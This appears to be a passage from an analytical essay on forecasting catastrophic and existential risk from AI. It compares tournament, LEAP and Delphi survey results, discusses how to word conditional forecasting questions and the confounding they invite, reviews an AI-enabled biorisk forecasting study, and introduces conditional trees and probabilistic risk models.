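By 2023, the two sides largely agreed that powerful AI would come, but disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that limited physical abilities would hold AI back, or that a long tail of tasks would still need people. They also thought that killing everyone would be hard, and that society would respond to the danger better than the concerned group expected.

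The gap was much smaller when the Institute asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that at least one of several bad outcomes would happen within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a very low level of human well-being. On these figures, the two groups look much less like optimists and pessimists. But the question changed both the period and the outcomes, so the answers don't show how much each change narrowed the gap, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead.

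These differences rested on different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has never gone extinct, while the concerned participants began with the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting the future.

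Risk estimates depend heavily on whether forecasters treat catastrophe or survival as the outcome that requires several things to happen. Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it. The risk is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with the same conditional chance, the chance of survival is 33% and the risk is 67%. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader noted that the concerned participants themselves described survival as needing many things to go right. Another suggested that they relied on long arguments because they had to explain why the future would differ from the past, whereas sceptics could point to the historical record. A third replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade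 a group of people with good track records is a strong sign against it.

Some explanations for the lack of persuasion have little to do with evidence. Karger and colleagues think it would be less puzzling if participants had looked for confirmation of what they already believed instead of weighing the evidence impartially, with little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome in their lifetimes. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. This pattern is consistent with bias, but it would also appear if the believers were right that the danger will come from systems that do not exist yet.

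Recruitment could also have widened the gap. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call for volunteers on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked people to begin by answering questions about their views on existential risk. Experts who volunteer through such a forum probably worry more than the average specialist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so accuracy so far doesn't show which group to believe.

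### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in regular waves. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophes. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

For the largest harms, LEAP kept the 2022 definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but asked about two versions of the future. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities for a catastrophe directly caused by AI were:

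| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the forecast risk by five for the two later dates and by about twelve for 2030. The panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that this is mainly because fast progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and roughly 30% in the slow one.

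The tournament's AI experts had given 12% for 2100 without assuming any scenario. An overall forecast is the average of the forecasts for each scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is. If the panel's forecast for moderate progress lies between its forecasts for the other two scenarios, its overall figure should be below 10%. The comparison therefore shows no sign that experts became more pessimistic about this outcome between 2022 and 2026, although AI advanced a great deal. It is only a rough comparison, because the two panels had different members.

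LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this 70%, slightly above the median expert's 62%, despite superforecasters' scepticism about extinction. The median member of the public gave it 35%. Respondents most often expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They thought deliberate use of AI as a weapon was a less likely cause, so these figures are of little help in estimating the risk of epidemics.

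*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, run over three rounds in late 2025. The team, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which anonymous participants see one another's answers and reasons and then revise their own. Each expert rated risks within their own expertise by dividing probability among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

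On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures against AI risk. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective measures, both estimates fell to 12%, but no risk fell below 5%. The researchers described these measures briefly to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

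### How definitions and samples drive the spread

These forecasts, together with two surveys of opinion about extinction, differ in almost every respect that matters:

| Who answered | Harm | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% (median) |
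| "Concerned" group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 50.5% (mean) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| MIT panel, 2025 | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or severe intangible harm | 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks (mean) |

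The definition of harm can matter more than the choice of forecaster. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of the death of a tenth of humanity and a 3% chance of extinction, a fourfold difference. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of the smaller kind of disaster by 2050 and a 1% to 5% chance of the death of a tenth of humanity by then. Those two estimates differ by a factor of 12 to 62, more than the roughly eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction by 2100.

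Two groups gave very different answers to similar questions about AI catastrophe. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question before an event about AI extinction, and their median fell in the 40% to 60% range. People who attend such an event probably worry about AI extinction more than most, but this may not explain the whole difference. The organisers had also changed the wording slightly and used ranges instead of free answers, and AI had improved in the two years since the researchers' survey.

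An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports forecasts from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. In March 2026, its users' mean forecast for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with about 3 percentage points of it due to AI. The AI share is the same as the tournament experts' median and eight times the superforecasters'.

The result also depends on whether the mean or the median is reported. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

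All of this bears on the most puzzling contrast among the recent results, which is between LEAP's experts and the MIT panel. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that their smaller disaster, an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, would happen by 2050. They thought that if it did, there was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives very roughly a 16% chance by 2031. The MIT panel gave at least 10% to each of 18 risks over about the same period, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

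Taken at face value, the MIT figures imply a far higher risk. The chance that at least one risk causes a catastrophe would be no lower than 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. If 18 risks were independent and had a 10% chance each, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because they did not ask for a combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

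The thresholds are also more similar than they look, since a loss of $100 billion meets either one, though the MIT definition adds intangible harms. LEAP asked about a single event, whereas several of the MIT risks, such as unemployment and false information, do damage gradually. The MIT figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise, and they come from people rating the risks they specialise in. The MIT study's "at least 10%" is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths, since the experts may have been thinking mainly of financial losses or harm to democracy.

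### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of the extinction forecasts. They argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they published in 2024 and reissued in 2026 with a new preface, where they say the estimates had become no more rigorous. They argue that a probability has no authority by itself. People trust numbers because numbers usually come from a tested method, so a guess stated as a percentage misleads them even when the forecaster is honest.

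Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways in which a forecaster could convince a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases. Insurers do this for car accidents, and Tetlock defends doing it even for unusual political events, such as a country leaving the euro. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think human extinction from AI is far more unusual than those examples. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly industrial accidents, but they think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

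A forecaster could also deduce the probability from a reliable model of the world. Scientists can partly do this for asteroid impacts, where the system is purely physical and they also have past observations. No comparable theory exists for how AI and society will develop, so forecasters have to rely on subjective judgement, which is what the tournament and the surveys collected. The sceptic then has to trust forecasters whose track records cover much shorter periods.

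Their argument about legitimacy would apply even if some of the forecasts were right. A government that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so to them, and in a liberal democracy that justification should not rely on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This duty is stronger when a policy imposes large burdens and spreads them unevenly. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would require a sacrifice from the people and companies who benefit from open models. If an official could tell them only that a panel's median forecast was 3%, that would not explain why they should make the sacrifice.

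The best reply is that a government can't avoid judging the risk. If it allows the release of a dangerous model, it exposes the public to that risk because it believes, on equally disputed grounds, that the danger is small enough. It also owes a justification to the people who would be harmed. If the government states its probability, critics can at least see the belief behind the decision and check whether it treats similar risks alike.

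An uncertain estimate can also be good enough for a particular decision. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as for a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". A safeguard that cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth would save about 580,000 expected lives if the superforecasters' median forecast for 2050 (0.73%) is right, and 4 million if the experts' (5%) is. Both figures assume 800 million deaths, the minimum for a catastrophe in the tournament. A cheap safeguard is worth having on either forecast, but the case for a very expensive one could depend on which group is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest there. The calculation also needs an estimate of how well the safeguard works, which may be just as uncertain.

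Other researchers would still estimate probabilities but report more than one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates randomness from ignorance with the example of a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But the evidence directly supports a star on only one of the six sides, so what Lohn calls Belief is 1/6. It rules out a star on only two sides, so Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and it would shrink as the person saw more sides.

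Two experts could therefore both give a p(doom) of 25% while having very different amounts of evidence. One might have strong evidence, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe, so that Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. The other might have almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, and arrive at 25% from the little there is. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. The answers would show where research could help most, but they wouldn't settle what a government should do when there is little evidence either way.

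Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general, and they write that quantifying forecasts is good. Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. They also accept that forecasts of extinction from AI may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include a developer deciding whether to release a model.

Their objection is weaker for the harms that developers now test for. An AI-assisted epidemic, for example, has partial precedents in natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and past attempts at biological attack, and forecasters can find some evidence about each step towards it. The resulting probability would still be uncertain, but officials could explain how it was derived and critics could identify which step was wrong.

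## Writing the question: how much does a capability change the risk?

Critics can find the faulty step in a forecast only if they know exactly which question the forecasters answered. "Will AI cause a pandemic?" is too vague. One person will think of a terrorist with a chatbot and another of an accident in a laboratory that uses AI, and they may have different decades in mind. The average of their answers would mean little, and we couldn't tell from later events whose answer was better.

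Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, lists five things that a forecast must fix if it is to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. He wrote the list for a proposal to make forecasts a trigger for regulation, but it is useful for any forecast of this kind. His worked example is about GPT-7, a hypothetical future OpenAI model:

| What the question must fix | Abaluck's example |
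|---|---|
| Conditioning event | OpenAI gives developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
| Time horizon | By 1 June 2029 |
| Place or population | Anywhere in the world, counting human deaths |
| Causal role of the model | GPT-7 was a "but-for" cause of the deaths or contributed substantially to them |

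Abaluck's question asks whether the model contributed substantially to the harm. Suppose attackers use GPT-7, but would have used an equally good rival model if OpenAI had withheld it. GPT-7 contributed substantially, so the answer is yes, although withholding it would have saved nobody. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the but-for risk, which is the risk of harm that would not happen without the release. Investigators will find substantial contribution easier to establish, because they need to discover only what the attackers did, not what they would have done otherwise.

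The example also doesn't fix how long attackers will have had the model. OpenAI could release GPT-7 at any time before June 2028, so attackers might have had it for one year or two when the question closes. If the risk per month is small and constant, two years of access carries about twice the risk of one. Changing the time horizon to "within twelve months of release" would remove that ambiguity.

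### From a vague question to a resolvable one

The same five parts can turn a vague worry like "Would AI as good as a virologist make a pandemic more likely?" into a question that someone can eventually settle.

A forecasting question has to replace "as good as a virologist" with something an evaluator can observe. The Forecasting Research Institute used a score on the VCT, asking forecasters to suppose that an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists in a test in the first quarter of 2026. A question writer would still need to decide whether a model inside a company counts, whether its safeguards are switched on, and whether it must take the whole test. *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, gives a result for only the questions without images, and cautions readers against treating it as a score on the full test.

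"Pandemic" can become "a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people", but "human-caused" needs a definition too. If it includes laboratory accidents, part of the baseline risk doesn't come from attacks. Suppose accidents account for 0.2 percentage points of a 0.3% annual risk and attacks for the other 0.1. A model that triples the risk of attack then raises the total to only 0.5%. The question should also name the organisation whose death count will settle it, since official counts and later estimates can differ greatly.

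The writer has to choose whether the epidemic must start or pass 100,000 deaths within the year, because one that starts in December 2028 might not reach that toll until the following spring. An epidemic anywhere in the world counts, so the question doesn't need to name a place.

That leaves the model's causal role. The writer could count only epidemics in which an AI model played a part, as Abaluck does. But investigators may never learn what the attackers typed, especially if they ran a downloaded model on their own computers. The alternative is to ask about all human-caused epidemics twice, with and without the capability, and compare the answers. The Institute's study compared forecasts in roughly this way. With its dates, a finished question might read:

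*Suppose that by 31 March 2026 an independent evaluator finds that a publicly available AI model has matched the best of five teams of virologists on the full VCT. What is the probability that a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, begins anywhere in the world during 2028 and kills more than 100,000 people within twelve months, according to the World Health Organization's estimate?*

Forecasters would then answer again on the assumption that no model had done so.

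The extra words make a question harder to read. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the Institute turned experts' loose suggestions into resolvable questions. The team drafted several versions of each question and compared how well they captured the expert's meaning, how easy they were to resolve and how much mental effort they required. The team also looked for cases in which a question would resolve the wrong way. For the VCT question, a model without the skill might meet the condition because its training data included the answers, and a highly skilled model might fail because it refused to answer.

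### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

The difference between the two answers measures the effect of the capability only if the two imagined worlds are otherwise alike. They rarely are, because models reach a high score early mainly in worlds where AI in general is improving fast. Those worlds may also have better laboratory robots, better tools for biological design and more companies with powerful models. A forecaster who hears about the score will reasonably infer some of this and raise her estimate. Her conditional forecast can be correct even though part of the increase comes from these other changes and not from the models' virology skill.

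Statisticians call this confounding. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) describes it as crediting a treatment with an effect that comes from some other systematic difference between the treated and the untreated. The invented figures below show how large the error can be. They divide 100 equally likely futures by how fast AI improves in general and by whether a model reaches the VCT score early:

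| | Futures with the score | Annual risk | Futures without it | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid general progress | 15 | 1.3% | 5 | 1.0% |
| Ordinary progress | 5 | 0.5% | 75 | 0.2% |
| All futures | 20 | 1.1% | 80 | 0.25% |

Virology skill adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk at either speed of progress. But the two conditional forecasts in the bottom row differ by 0.85 points, because three-quarters of the futures with the score also have rapid progress, compared with one in 16 of the others. A regulator who stopped models from gaining virology skill but left the rest of AI alone would get about a third of the benefit they might expect from those forecasts.

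The conditional forecasts will instead understate the danger of the skill itself if the countries whose companies reach the score first are also unusually good at detecting outbreaks.

Whoever writes the question also has to specify whether forecasters should count reactions to the score. For example, governments might respond to it by tightening the rules on DNA orders, which would lower the risk. Someone forecasting the capability's total effect should include that reduction, because the capability led to it. A developer that wants to know how dangerous a release would be with today's defences should leave it out.

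*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* points out that a biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. If a safeguard is worth adopting whenever a capability adds more than 0.2 points of risk, both 0.3 and 0.85 justify it. If the cut-off is 0.5, only 0.85 does, so the bias reverses the decision.

Abaluck accepts that decision-makers would ideally have forecasts of how each possible policy would change the risk. But those forecasts depend heavily on the details of the policy, so he thinks conditional forecasts are more informative about whether some action is needed, though he concedes that they don't show which one.

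We can't check the answer afterwards, because only one of the two worlds will exist. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes between being correct about conditions that can occur and being correct about counterfactual ones, which nobody can observe. Climate scientists face the same limit when they forecast temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. A forecaster with a good record on conditions that came true might deserve some trust on the others, but we would be inferring that from her general skill.

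### Wording that brings the two closer

The most direct remedy is to ask about a change to one thing. Instead of "suppose a model reaches this score", the question could read "suppose that a model gains this skill, while all other AI systems and all defences develop as you would otherwise expect". *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a survey on cyberattacks that comes close to this. Murray and colleagues told cybersecurity experts to assume that a particular task from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was the hardest that a language model could solve. The experts then estimated how likely someone with access to that model would be to develop working malware, compared with 25% for someone without a model. Only the model's ability varied between questions, so the experts had little reason to change their other assumptions.

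This wording can produce strange assumptions. For example, developers may be unable to build a model that is very good at troubleshooting virology experiments but no better at planning or chemistry. Forecasters who find the assumption absurd may ignore it and answer the ordinary conditional question.

A survey could also hold the suspected confounder fixed. The Institute's LEAP panel forecast the risk of AI catastrophe under slow and rapid progress, and a survey could ask about the VCT within each of those scenarios. In the invented example, this would give the correct 0.3 points in both rows. However, the question writer has to guess what the confounders are, and each added scenario requires another pair of forecasts.

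Questions about a decision can go wrong in the same way as questions about a test. Abaluck's example assumes that OpenAI releases GPT-7 without enhanced safeguards. A company that did this might be in a desperate race with competitors, or its government might have stopped enforcing safety rules, and either situation would be dangerous for other reasons. Asking forecasters to imagine that the company chose by lottery whether to release the model with or without the safeguards would avoid this problem, because the result of a lottery isn't evidence about the company or the government.

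Real lotteries can also encourage honest forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) analyses markets in which traders forecast the result of each available action and the organiser then chooses one. If the organiser always chooses the action with the best forecast, traders do not always have a reason to be honest, because nobody will test their forecasts for the rejected actions. Choosing at random, with better odds for the more promising actions, can restore the incentive. A responsible developer would not decide by lottery whether to release a potentially catastrophic model, but it could randomise minor choices, such as which customers receive a new safeguard first.

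It also helps to collect both forecasts from the same people and report how much each person's estimate changes. Suppose three experts raise their estimates from 0.1% to 1.5%, from 0.3% to 0.4%, and from 1% to 2%. The group median rises by 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the median of the individual increases is 1 point, and one expert's estimate rises by only 0.1 points.

### The 2025 biorisk study

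These problems are all relevant to the study behind the epidemic forecasts. According to TIME, the Institute surveyed its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, think-tank researchers and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity. Those workshops may have attracted people who were already worried about AI. Twenty-seven of the 46 experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

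Participants forecast the epidemic risk for 2028 as things stood, and then again under 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some capability by early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
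| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar, but its summary doesn't give their medians separately. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, AI experts gave AI catastrophes several times the probability that superforecasters did. The biorisk question was much narrower, with a near date and a defined capability, which may have left less room for different worldviews. The participants were also different. The agreement between the groups makes the forecast seem less like a product of one profession's habits, but both groups could still be wrong in the same direction.

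The medians also don't show how much individuals disagreed. The 95% confidence interval around each expert median in the Institute's chart indicates how precisely the sample locates the middle of expert opinion, not how far apart the experts were. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a later survey of 77 forecasters on a similar question. The median was again 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If forecasters at the two ends of that range both thought a capability would multiply the risk by five, the lower one would expect it to add 0.02 percentage points and the higher one 4 points. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, those increases amount to 20 and 4,000 additional expected deaths a year. Knowing that a capability makes an epidemic five times more likely therefore isn't enough to weigh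 its costs and benefits.

The results suggest that the experts were reacting partly to AI progress in general. Several other capabilities raised the median by about as much as the VCT result did, which could happen if forecasters took every scenario as a sign that AI was advancing quickly. The increases may also be similar because each capability would remove the same obstacle for an attacker. In either case, adding the increases together would count the same risk several times.

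The order of the medians is also odd. The VCT tests knowledge, whereas the influenza scenario assumes that half of all non-experts can actually make a virus. The influenza scenario sounds much more dangerous, yet its median is slightly lower. Influenza is only one virus and most strains would not cause a catastrophe, so the order may not be a mistake. With only 46 experts, the gap could also be noise. Either way, the figures are too rough to rank capabilities by differences of a quarter of a percentage point.

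The most encouraging forecasts were about safeguards. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% assumes that AI companies keep their most advanced models closed, so that nobody can download them, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. It also assumes that major economies require suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures appear to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added to the 0.3% baseline. They also brought the forecast close to the baseline in a milder scenario, in which AI helped 10% of non-experts.

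That comparison somewhat overstates how much the safeguards reduce the risk from AI, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI and so lower the baseline. If the baseline fell from 0.3% to 0.15%, AI would account for 0.25 points of the remaining 0.4%, instead of 0.1. The total risk would be the same, but a developer could not conclude that its models had become almost harmless. The forecast may also reflect more than the safeguards, since a world in which major economies agree on such laws probably takes biosecurity more seriously in general. The new American rules on DNA orders meet only part of the forecast's assumption, which covers several economies and the models themselves.

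### The virology result that came early

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, was testing models on the VCT during the survey, and in April 2025 it reported that o3 had succeeded. Most participants had expected this result only after 2030. The Institute thinks AI has probably also met a second of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

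The missed date doesn't refute the 1.5% forecast. Someone can be wrong about when a dam will break and right about which villages will flood. But it does affect the 0.3%, because the two numbers have to fit together. If a forecaster gives a probability q that AI will reach the score, and a risk r if it does not, her overall forecast must be the weighted average:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 20%. If q is 5%, r is about 0.24%. So one person who held both of the median expert's forecasts must have thought the VCT result was unlikely by early 2026, which fits the dates participants gave. Once the result arrived, she could no longer hold both an overall forecast of 0.3% and a conditional forecast of 1.5%. She should either raise the overall forecast or explain why the conditional one was wrong.

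TIME took the first option in its headline, "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". But the experts had forecast the risk in a world they thought improbable, where AI matched top virologists years earlier than they expected, rather than the risk from the AI of mid-2025. When they learned that AI had already matched top virologists, they could have concluded that AI was more advanced than they had realised, which supports a forecast of 1.5% or more. Or they could have concluded that the test was easier for AI than they had realised, so passing it was weaker evidence that AI could help an attacker. Someone who thinks the two explanations equally likely, and would forecast 1.5% under the first and 0.5% under the second, should now forecast 1%.

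The early date also left more time for further progress. Participants had imagined AI reaching the score less than two years before 2028 began, but it did so almost three years before. By 2028 the best models may be far beyond the level in the question, which would make 1.5% too low as a forecast for that year. Stronger protections on new models, however, reduce the risk.

The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' later survey gave a median of 0.3% after the VCT result was public, which shows no sign of a fivefold rise. They were not the same people as in the first study, and their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised their answers. Asking the original participants again would be a better test. TIME reported that the Institute planned to do this, to see whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted.

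*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the team compared AI with the virologists because of what the forecasters had said. Testing first would have been more useful. An organisation that already knows what current models can do can tell forecasters and ask for an ordinary forecast, instead of asking them to imagine a capability that already exists. It can then use conditional questions for the next level of capability.

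Both groups failed. Superforecasters may be good at turning evidence into probabilities, and they had a good record in world politics, but their picture of AI was outdated. The experts' knowledge of biology didn't help them, because the date depended on how fast AI was improving.

### Conditional trees

A study can also fail by asking precise questions about the wrong events. McCaslin and colleagues tested conditional trees as a way to find better questions. A conditional tree starts from a final question and works back to events that would change the forecaster's answer. Each event has a multiplier, the factor by which learning of it changes the probability. In the team's made-up example, learning that someone is vaccinated halves the chance that they are infected, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. An initial chance of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise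 to 17.5%.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. The final question was whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. In interviews of about an hour, participants gave a probability and then named events, usually at three successive dates, that would change it substantially. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, given the earlier events in the tree. The Institute offered $1,000 to people whose interviews produced the most valuable questions. Its team worded the 75 resulting questions so that the experts could focus on the substance.

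Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their forecast of extinction would change depending on whether it happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to change a forecaster's estimate. They report it as a share of the total uncertainty about the final question.

The invented events below show why both the probability and the size of the change matter. A forecaster starts with a 2% probability of some disaster, and her uncertainty is measured by the Brier score she expects, p(1 − p):

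| Near-term event | Chance of the event | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.1% | 52% | 1.95% | 1.3% |
| C | 10% | 11% | 1% | 4.6% |

Event C is the best subject for a question because it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast substantially. Event A is as likely as not but would barely change the forecast, while Event B would change it greatly but almost certainly won't happen.

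One of the study's most informative questions asked whether AI systems would take away people's basic freedoms on a large scale by 2030. The wording of the interview prompt would have left room for argument about what counted, so the finished version lists specific tests and resolves as yes if any one is met. For example, one test is met if AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, and another if they restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. On average, the eight superforecasters' answers implied that learning the outcome would remove 3.55% of their uncertainty about extinction. The highest score, 6.34%, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths and meeting an ineffectual response.

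These percentages are small, but ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites did much worse, with the best scoring 0.28%. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison beat all ten. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from interviews were nine times as informative on average. The websites were not looking for questions that would predict extinction, so the comparison mainly shows that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is.

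The evidence has other weaknesses. The panel had only eight people, and some of their forecasts took no more than a minute. The measure also depends on people correctly predicting how they would change their minds. Researchers can begin to check this when the questions resolve in 2030.

The links in a tree don't have to be causal, and McCaslin and colleagues did not ask participants to limit themselves to causes. A useful event may be only a symptom of danger, as smoke is of fire. A tree that includes symptoms is fine for deciding what to watch but a poor basis for deciding what to prevent, because suppressing a symptom can leave the risk unchanged and remove the warning.

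The same method could produce a better set of questions about epidemics. Experts might propose events such as a new laboratory trial showing large benefits for novices, police uncovering a serious plot that relied on AI, or suppliers failing a test of their DNA screening. Superforecasters could then estimate how likely each event was and how much it should change their estimate of the annual risk. The VCT result would have been a good candidate in early 2025, when participants thought it both improbable and important, but AI has since passed the test, so forecasters can no longer use it to distinguish between future risks.

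## Building a model from capability to harm

A forecaster who puts the annual risk of a deadly epidemic at 0.3% has combined her beliefs about attackers, laboratories and public health in her head. With a risk model, she would write those beliefs down as separate estimates and combine them by arithmetic. Engineers developed this approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, for systems such as nuclear power stations, where individual parts fail often but disasters are too rare to estimate their probability from past cases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to trace how a disaster could happen. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as the failure of one component, and follows the possible consequences.

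Analysts split the path from capability to harm into steps partly because they can find evidence for some steps even when they have none for the whole path. They have no data on AI-assisted epidemics, but governments publish the number of biology graduates, and researchers keep records of terrorist plots. Splitting the path also lets analysts put each question to the people who know most about it and match each capability test to the step it measures.

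### How errors build up

Splitting a probability into several estimates adds error, because each estimate has its own. Suppose a model multiplies six numbers, each of which is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are unrelated, some numbers will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 5.5. If all six are twice as high as they should be, the product will be 64 times too high. The errors might well be in the same direction if one worried or complacent person supplies all the numbers.

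Steps can also depend on one another. Suppose an attack has two difficult steps. One attacker in ten is skilled and has a 50% chance of success at each step, and the other nine have a 1% chance at each. The average chance of success is 5.9% at either step, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 0.35% for the whole attack. The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high, because most of the attackers who complete the first step are skilled. The analyst should instead multiply the average chance of completing the first step by the chance that attackers who completed it also complete the second.

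Omissions can make the estimate too high or too low. Leaving out a step that only one attacker in ten would get through makes it ten times too high, while leaving out a whole route to catastrophe, such as an attack by a well-funded group, makes it too low.

### Righetti's model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this approach to one kind of biological attack. Righetti, who works at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, models deliberate epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years and are started by one to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. He chose these attackers because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. Since the model leaves out states and larger groups, he suggests treating its results as a lower bound on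 the total biological risk from AI.

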